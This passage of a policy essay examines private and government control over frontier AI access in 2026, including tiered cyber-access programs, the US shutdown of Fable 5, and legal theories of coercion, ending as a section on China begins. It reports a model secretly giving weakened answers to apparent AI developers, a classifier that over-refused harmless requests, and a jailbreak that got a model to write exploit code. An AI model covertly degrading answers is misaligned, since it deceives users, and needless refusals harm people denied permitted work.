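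The program, now part of a product line called Daybreak, has since become more selective at its highest level of access. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, many of whom had had requests refused by ordinary frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Daybreak customers got GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI classes as having critical cyber capability, before the wider public.

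By the end of November 2026 the two companies had similar systems.

| Level of access | Who can apply | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Writing attack tools and breaking into systems with the owner's consent |
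| Anthropic: Specialized | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Attacking power grids, payment networks and similar systems as an authorized test |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but usually not from GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
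| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations, with a further approval | Use of the specialized model |

An independent researcher with Blue access normally gets the same answers from Astra as any other customer. OpenAI says its reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor requires a judgment about merit, which is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria the company promised in April.

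In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant reported that he had passed the outside identity check but OpenAI still would not verify him. He suspected a software bug. A support employee replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the process "does not support retries or appeals", though support staff later said they would continue looking into it. This is one person's complaint, but a government official who refused a license without explanation or appeal would have trouble defending the decision in court.

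### The restriction users couldn't see

When Fable 5's safeguards block a question about hacking, the user sees a notice. Anthropic originally planned to make the model's answers less useful to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

The policy appeared in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic gave the design of AI chips and of systems for training large models as examples of work it wanted to hinder. It noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. In a passage that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, Anthropic also gave a safety reason, the fear of speeding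 up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Hiding the restriction would presumably have made it harder to evade.

The policy angered AI researchers. Dean Ball, who has proposed private certification as an alternative to licensing, called it "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source startup, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Interconnects accepted that Anthropic was entitled to impose visible limits but objected to the hidden one.

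On June 11, two days after releasing the model, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and changed the policy, but kept the restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that users would now see when the model refused a request or passed it to a weaker model. The company warned that the new version might also flag innocent requests, according to Exame's *Anthropic volta atrás em medida que impedia construção de IAs avançadas* (2026). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

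The 0.03 percent figure, or three requests in every 10,000, isn't very reassuring. If nearly all of those requests came from people who build AI models, those people could have received bad answers often. A researcher who tested a new training method with code that Anthropic had deliberately weakened might have concluded that the method didn't work. Unlike the writers whom Parliament's licensers turned down, he wouldn't have known that he had been refused, so he couldn't have complained or switched to a competitor.

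The speed of the reversal is a point in favor of private control, since few governments would have changed a rule in two days. But customers could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, and no law required the company to act on their objections.

### What defenders did with the time

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that software companies needed a head start on criminals. Their software already had flaws, and a company that finds one first has a chance to fix it.

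Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) provides some evidence that they used the time. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model in a previous version. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

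Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Maintainers had fixed 75, or 14 percent, of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had told them about.

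Anthropic said that many repairs were still to come, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. It also admitted that the maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, complained that almost none of those it found had been patched, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. His complaint about patching fits the open-source figures but not Mozilla's. He gave no evidence that other models were as good, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. He was right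 that outsiders could not check most of the results, since Anthropic chose what to publish. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but withholding them meant the public had to take the program's benefits largely on trust.

Companies were also repairing software with a model anyone could buy, which is a less obvious problem for Anthropic's argument. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security product had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the faster pace mainly to companies fixing their own code. This suggests that after the first few weeks there were too few people to make repairs, and that keeping the best model from other defenders did nothing to relieve that shortage. Keeping it from attackers still had some value, but nobody can count the break-ins this prevented.

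Defenders of private control also say that a developer understands its model best. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts this as a reason to let developers restrict dangerous capabilities, because they may see a danger before anyone else. But he warns of "authority without consequence". A developer may know that its model can attack a power grid without knowing whether a particular utility needs to test its grid next week, and the utility, rather than the developer, will suffer if the test doesn't happen. Wang would let developers limit what a model can do but leave decisions about particular actions to the organization that is accountable for them. He has a stake in this argument because he previously proposed a system for recording and approving such decisions, though the distinction between limiting capabilities and deciding on actions doesn't depend on his system.

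Anthropic has a way to share the benefits of a model without giving direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a business can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without being able to ask the model for an attack. This is less restrictive than refusing the business altogether, but it does little for a researcher who wants to study the model itself.

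### Who goes without

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he objects that a few companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may pursue. Universities produced many of the ideas behind today's models but essentially can't get access to the best systems built on them. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier" and thinks it makes AI less safe because fewer people can find the companies' mistakes. He objected to the hidden restriction on Fable 5 because Anthropic had "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

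He wants public money, philanthropy and companies to pay for a shared research center with enough computing power for frontier work. This would give researchers somewhere else to go, although he concedes the center could not match the largest companies' budgets. The center would also have to decide who could use its own most dangerous models, so it might need to restrict access too.

Pravin Kaushal, an entrepreneur writing from India in The Wire, points out that Anthropic promises AI will help cure most diseases, yet advised against using its flagship public model for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic gave the full version to a few vetted partners. It has since opened an application program for life scientists, which partly addresses his complaint, but a laboratory in Pune still depends on an American company's judgment of its work to get access.

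Kaushal also notes that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, while the safeguards on leading commercial models divert much defensive work to weaker models. He says attackers face no such filter, which is true of those who run their own model but not of those who use Fable 5. He proposes a modest remedy in which governments would refuse to buy a model unless its developer published how often its safeguards blocked legitimate requests. This would let outsiders judge how companies control access without giving that control to an official.

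Small security firms face other obstacles. Anthropic will consider a firm for Red Team Access only if it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two testers with recognized certificates, and meets other requirements. These requirements seem reasonable, but they exclude a talented pair of programmers who started last month. A firm also needs separate approval for each product it builds on the less restricted models, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model directly. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which also sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day. Nobody has yet measured how much early access helped them, but it could be a large advantage if access matters as much as Anthropic believes.

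Open-source maintainers could apply for access, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations in April and offered another $35 million in credits in August. But the program made more work for many maintainers who hadn't chosen to join it, because other people used the model to find flaws that the maintainers then had to fix. The maintainers lacked time, and the credits pay only for more use of Claude.

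The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments which depend on American models now know they can lose access overnight, as they did when Washington intervened in June, and may turn to Chinese models instead. It also argues that restrictions use up money and attention that should go to repairing software, since rival models will soon have the same abilities. The article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but its main concern is that a less scrupulous company could use the precedent to justify controlling who gets AI and what answers they receive.

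### Property and coercion

Anthropic's simplest defense is that it owns the model and should be able to choose whom to supply, as a baker can. On this view, Glasswing was a private choice, whereas a license would have been state interference.

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale attacked that distinction in "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923). He observed that the law lets a hungry man eat but forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else, as nearly all food does. The owner will usually let him have it for money, but to get money he has to work for someone who owns a farm or a factory, on terms that the employer accepts. No official orders him to take the job, yet property law makes it very hard for him to refuse. Workers have power over employers too, since the law lets them withhold their labor. Hale did not think that all this coercion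 was wrong. He thought that the law distributes it, and that a legislature that changes the distribution isn't introducing coercion where there was none.

The argument applies to Mythos almost unchanged. If Anthropic refused a researcher access and she copied the model from its servers, the police could arrest her and a court could order her to delete it. If an approved customer shared his access with her, Anthropic could sue him for breaking his contract. Anthropic's power to refuse access therefore depends partly on the state's power to enforce the refusal. Some of the rules involved are specific. For example, a legislature could stop companies from enforcing contract terms that forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competitor. That would reduce Anthropic's power over its rivals without creating an agency or requiring a license.

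Cass Sunstein, the critic of the strong precautionary principle, made a similar argument in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day. Sunstein thought the judges' choice of baseline was a deeper mistake than their interference with the legislature, which is what lawyers usually criticize. The judges treated the wages and hours produced by existing property and contract law as natural, so they saw a limit on hours as government action and the absence of one as government staying out. In 1937 the Court used a different baseline, under which having no minimum wage was also a policy. It upheld a minimum wage for women and described low pay as a kind of subsidy from the community to employers, because taxpayers had to support workers who couldn't live on their wages.

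The government already intervenes in AI by protecting the models' owners, and those owners decide who may use the strongest systems. Critics of licensing therefore can't win the argument by saying that the government should leave AI alone.

Defenders of licensing can't settle the debate with Hale's argument either. It shows that property law gives Anthropic power over researchers, but a licensing agency would have power over both and would probably leave Anthropic's property rights in place. A researcher might then need permission from both the agency and Anthropic. Both arrangements involve coercion, but not necessarily the same amount. A person can consistently object to a 90 percent tax even though a 10 percent tax is also coercive.

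Some libertarians reject Hale's starting point. They hold that people can own what they make whether or not a state exists, so a state that stops theft is protecting a right, not handing out power. This is a serious reply, but it applies less well to an AI model than to a loaf of bread, because developers train their models on the writing of millions of people who never agreed to it. Legislatures and courts have to decide whether that is lawful. Even someone who believes in natural property rights would need a further argument that those rights include keeping a model's answers out of a competitor's training data.

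Owners have also never had a complete right to choose their customers. English and American courts long required innkeepers and carriers to serve any traveler who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse. A legislature could similarly require AI companies to give access to every defender who met published criteria. That would limit the companies' power without licensing anyone, though it might force them to supply customers they had good reason to distrust.

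### The reversal test

If no baseline is neutral, people may favor whichever arrangement they already have. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this in "The Reversal Test" (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, and also bad to decrease it has to explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect a bias toward the status quo.

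The test can be applied to how much control companies have over access. A critic of licensing may say that transferring some of this control to the state would be a mistake. Would it then be good to give the companies more control, for example by letting them degrade answers in secret again? A critic who rejects both changes has to explain why the arrangement of late 2026 is better than giving companies either more or less control. The critic can't easily appeal to long experience, because the arrangement was only months old and both companies kept changing it.

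Defenders of licensing who want AI companies to face an agency like the Food and Drug Administration should also ask whether that agency has about the right amount of power over drugs. If Peltzman was even roughly right about the 1962 amendments, the agency may have too much power, and the existence of drug licensing is no reason to copy it.

Bostrom and Ord did not claim that the status quo is always wrong. Change can be disruptive, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. A critic of licensing might reasonably say that a company can abandon a bad access policy in two days, while a licensing agency could last for decades. That reason for preferring the present arrangement would pass the test. A defender of licensing could answer that a company can abandon a good policy just as quickly.

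### When the other company also says no

A company's refusal is less final than a state's. If Anthropic turns a researcher down, she can still try OpenAI, whereas a state that refuses her a license closes every legal route. The applicant who couldn't get past OpenAI's checks wrote that Anthropic had verified him immediately, so he got from a competitor the kind of access he would otherwise have had to appeal for.

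Applying to a second company helps a wrongly refused applicant only if the companies make different mistakes. If two companies each wrongly refuse 10 percent of qualified applicants, both will refuse only 1 percent when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10 percent when they use the same criteria. Axios describes the companies as converging on the same strategy, and neither lets individuals apply for its more powerful tiers, so an independent researcher who needs that access can't get it by trying the other company. She could in theory train her own model, but Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

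The reply also weakens the safety case for restricting access. If a rival offers an equally capable model to anyone Anthropic refuses, the refusal does little harm to researchers but also does little to stop criminals. If the rivals are as careful as Anthropic, the restriction may stop criminals, but the researchers it refuses have nowhere else to go. A company can stop criminals without shutting out researchers only if its rivals are better than it is at telling the two apart, and in that case it should copy its rivals' methods.

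A state's refusal is broader than a company's, but it usually gives the applicant more protection. An American agency normally has to follow published rules and give reasons, and a court can overturn its decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have published criteria, but neither has promised applicants an independent review. A researcher may therefore have more alternatives when companies control access, but a better chance of correcting an unfair decision when a public body does, if that body is bound by law.

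## The United States in 2026: permission without a licensing law

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models within two weeks of each other, without a licensing law.

### A voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was working on counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner got the model, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models were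 covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the section to require a license, but they can still use another law. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on the disclaimer in court.

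The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. By the time it came out in July, declining looked much riskier than when Trump signed the order.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company by letter not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a Commerce license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, unless they were permanent residents.

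Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had told it only verbally about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could write the same exploit. If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest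 in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), summarizes a different account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the bypass could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon. The two accounts conflict on the facts, and the letter gave no reasons, so outsiders can't use it to choose between them.

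Lutnick used export law. An "is informed" letter notifies one company that it needs a license for certain exports, and takes effect without the public consultation that a general rule requires. Officials had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns technology that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but his order applied to foreigners from every country.

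The larger legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Fable's weights stay on a server while the user sends a question and gets an answer. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power. The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access might then transfer the technology, but only after a lot of work, and the export rules don't usually treat that possibility as a release.

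### What had changed by June 30

On June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and customers got Fable back on July 1.

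Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Some users complained that Fable now refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also said that testers at the Commerce Department had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think that of the old safeguards, the worldwide shutdown is hard to explain, but Anthropic is the only source for their opinion.

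The other changes concerned Anthropic's relationship with the government. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to important models, staff to help test them and a "significant" amount of computing power. It was already doing some of this work. Lutnick could impose the license again if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed, and his letter gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

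A licensing law normally sets out what an applicant must do. Here the two sides settled the terms in private, and outsiders can't tell which of Anthropic's promises were related to the jailbreak.

### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to release the model only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch, but hadn't expected to be limited to about 20 partners and to need official approval for each customer.

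OpenAI had received only a request, but it complied and released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on June 26. It wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman then had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI said it had received a green light, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

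A developer may go along with such a request even if it thinks punishment is unlikely. Suppose waiting two weeks would cost it $50 million and a shutdown like Anthropic's would cost it $1 billion. Waiting has the lower expected cost if refusing would create more than a 5 percent chance of a shutdown. Officials could therefore get developers to cooperate for years without sending another letter.

### A secret framework and a public accord

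In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expected the framework to work mainly through delay. In *Locked Down*, he argued that an official who has already seen a model and dislikes something about it can let the tests drag on and "call back on Monday instead of Friday", without having to forbid the release.

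On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

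The vice chair is Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic. According to the Cato Institute, he has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato also complains that nobody has said which agency will judge whether companies keep their commitments, or what would count as breaking one. Even if the accord has no legal force, Michael's remark gives companies a strong reason to keep their promises and to interpret them as officials would like.

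### Who paid for the shutdown

The order targeted foreign users, who had no part in the talks. Allied governments and companies that used Mythos for defense also lost access to it. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build. Rozenshtein notes that such a rule could keep the researchers who understand a flaw from working on it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home.

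American customers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. One of them, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. That is an allegation, and Anthropic's older models were still on sale, but switching models took work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might be calling either model. The shutdown also lasted 18 days, a length that many contracts don't cover. Customers often get credits for a short outage and can cancel after a very long one.

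OpenAI could not sell GPT-5.6 widely for two weeks, but it could still sell GPT-5.5 while Fable was unavailable, so it may have gained some of Anthropic's customers. Developers with fewer contacts in Washington probably have more to fear from this kind of regulation. Altman could speak to two cabinet secretaries. A startup with an unexpectedly strong model might not know whom to call, and it could learn little from the terms Lutnick gave Anthropic.

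If the danger was real, leaving Fable online would have endangered people who had never used it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals hacked. But the order also put the public at some risk by taking Mythos 5 from the defenders in Project Glasswing for two weeks. Neither side has published an estimate of how much attackers or defenders lost.

### The case for acting quickly

The best argument for the order starts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Amazon had found a way past the safeguards within three days of the launch, and as a major investor in Anthropic it had little reason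 to exaggerate. An official could reasonably worry that more bypasses would follow.

An attack may take only hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months. Congress had not passed a law for this situation, and a detailed public explanation could have taught criminals the technique. If Sacks is right, officials had also tried asking first. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some basis in the public record.

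A shutdown can also be justified when the danger is unlikely. Suppose officials saw a 1 percent chance that criminals would use the bypass to do $10 billion in damage before Anthropic could close it. The expected damage is $100 million, which would justify a shutdown of up to ten days if each day cost users $10 million. A 2 percent chance would justify up to 20 days, longer than the actual shutdown lasted.

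These arguments support a short emergency order more than they support the one Lutnick sent. The risk of informing criminals was a reason to hide the technique from the public, but Anthropic needed the details to fix the problem. Urgency doesn't explain why the order applied "until further notice", when officials could have set a review date. By the second week, officials were holding daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, so they had time to write down what the company would have to do.

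### Power that officials don't have to use

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. On his account, one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to consider the other's interests. Pettit's classic example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master permits it, and the slave has to keep him in a good mood.

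Pettit's theory suggests that OpenAI was still not free on July 9, even though officials had stopped interfering, because they had not committed to any published rule and could restrict the model again if they changed their minds. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to appease an administration that could turn off its models whenever it liked. A company in that position may make concessions that nobody has demanded.

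The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the ordinary view of freedom can explain this. The slave can't both insult his master and go unpunished, so he has fewer options than a free man, and how many fewer depends on how likely the master is to punish him. If they are right, a power that officials will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. The compliance example works the same way. A developer who put the chance of a shutdown at 1 percent would ignore the request, though that estimate would be optimistic after June and Michael's remark.

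Pettit's theory is about the freedom of people, so the users and employees who lost access without anyone consulting them have a better complaint than a company worth $965 billion. The theory also counts against Anthropic, because before June 12 the company had largely decided for itself whether to expose the public to Fable's risks, and the people at risk had no control over that choice.

Domination is therefore a reason to control both governments and companies. Pettit thinks a law can restrict people without dominating them if they share control over it as equals. A statute on AI could come closer to meeting that condition than a private letter, at least for Americans. It would do less for a user in Toronto or Pune who can't vote in congressional elections.

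### Critics who disagree about regulation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, wants Congress to regulate frontier models. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and would give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. It warns that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats the same status, or hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but the public might never find out under a secret framework.

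The libertarian Cato Institute is more worried about speech. A president could claim that a model was dangerous when he really thought it was "too woke", and the company would have no published standard to appeal to. Cato calls Michael's comment a possible case of jawboning, in which officials use threats to get private companies to do what no law requires.

Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the June order "cartoonish". He pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China, yet was keeping the best American models from the British. He couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or held extreme views on national security.

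Leicht has the most sympathy for the officials. He thinks they have a duty to control dangerous systems and will do so even if libertarians object. He wants to divide that power among Congress, civilian agencies and outside evaluators before the intelligence agencies acquire all of it. He also suggests that people who fear AI and people who want more of it could form a coalition, because both have reason to distrust the security agencies' judgment.

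All four object to power without published limits. Their agreement carries some weight because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much the state should do about it. It doesn't prove that the June order was wrong, and they still disagree widely about what should replace it.

### What each safeguard would stop

A statute would make it harder for officials to find a new power in an old law, as Lutnick arguably did when he treated the use of a model as an export. But he relied on a statute too, the Export Control Reform Act, so a new law also needs precise terms. Leicht wants Congress to act before a disaster. He cites as a warning the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the September 11 attacks and which greatly expanded executive power.

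Published criteria would make it harder to single out one company. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four U.S. representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability as Fable and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard. With a published threshold, Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 was on the same side of it as Fable. Officials could still write a threshold that caught only a company they disliked. They would also have to keep the exact test questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

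A deadline would prevent the slow testing that Leicht expects, but only if applications are approved automatically when officials miss it, as new drug applications were under the 1938 law. Officials could get around the deadline by refusing an application on the last day, or by declaring it incomplete and restarting the review period.

Written reasons would have helped Anthropic begin its repair at once and made it harder for officials to act on a grudge without explanation. They would protect less well against a pretext. Anthropic says that probably no model can resist every jailbreak, so an official who wanted to punish a developer could nearly always cite a real flaw. The law would have to say how serious a flaw must be to justify action. Anthropic, Amazon and others are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack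 they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. The scale could be useful, but officials should check it carefully because the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

Courts can correct retaliation, but slowly. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures and ruled against them in August (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A different court had refused in April to halt a related designation (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). By the time a developer wins such a case, its model may be out of date. Export decisions are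 harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual procedure for reviewing agency decisions. Congress could require a hearing before a judge within days, but judges often defer to the government on national security.

A congressional override could end a restriction that most legislators opposed, but it would rarely work against a determined president, who could veto it and force Congress to find a two-thirds majority. Making orders lapse unless Congress approved them would be a much stronger protection, since the president would then need the votes. However, a necessary restriction could also lapse because Congress was deadlocked.

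Independent evaluators could expose a false technical claim. If several had tested Amazon's bypass in June, the public would not have had to choose between Anthropic's account and Sacks's. But evaluators couldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, and officials could choose ones who were likely to agree with them. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) discuss a proposal for the industry to supervise itself, as American stockbrokers do through FINRA. They point out that FINRA enforces federal law under a government agency's supervision, and that AI has no equivalent law or agency.

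An expiry date would keep an emergency order from becoming permanent by neglect, but officials could renew it indefinitely unless the law required new evidence for each renewal. Congress could also put an expiry date on the whole law, like the one that ended press licensing in 1695.

All of these safeguards apply to formal orders, and OpenAI never received one. Congress could require officials to publish any request to delay a model within a few days, even if the developer agreed to it. That would reveal a request like the one in June, but not a hint made by phone.

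### Would a formal license concentrate less power?

Informal pressure can delay releases almost as much as a license, even if officials intervene in only a few. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year. A license requiring a 30-day review of each would cause 600 days of delay in total. If officials instead ask for a 15-day delay to two models, the total is only 30 days. But if those requests frighten the developers of the other 18 into waiting 30 days for approval too, the total rises to 570 days, and none of the developers has a right to reasons or an appeal. Leicht thinks something like this has already happened, since no sane developer would now simply release a frontier model.

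A license would still give the state more power in some ways. Lutnick had reasons to settle quickly, because his legal theory was doubtful and a long ban on a leading American model could have reduced confidence in the whole industry. An agency with clear authority could refuse a model permanently, would outlast any one secretary, and could gradually extend its rules to more developers. Both systems favor large companies, since access to the cabinet helps under informal pressure and money for compliance helps under a license.

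The comparison depends most on whether the license would replace the informal powers or be added to them. If Congress created a licensing agency and left export law alone, a developer could pass every test and still receive a letter under export law. The Center for American Progress wants its proposed safeguards to apply whichever legal authority officials use. A licensing law could reduce arbitrary power if such a rule were in place, but would probably increase it otherwise.

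A license to release Fable 5 might not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic says the government helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Amazon's report reached officials afterward. An agency might well have approved the model on June 9 and wanted to suspend it on June 12. Officials would still have needed an emergency power. Congress could create one, with all of these limits, without requiring anyone to get a license.

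## China: a permission system for public AI services

In mainland China, a company generally needs government clearance before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The rules have been in force since August 2023, long enough to see some of the effects of a permission system on competition and on what models may say.

The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices the internet for forbidden content. Six other central agencies issued the rules with it, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

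### Who has to file

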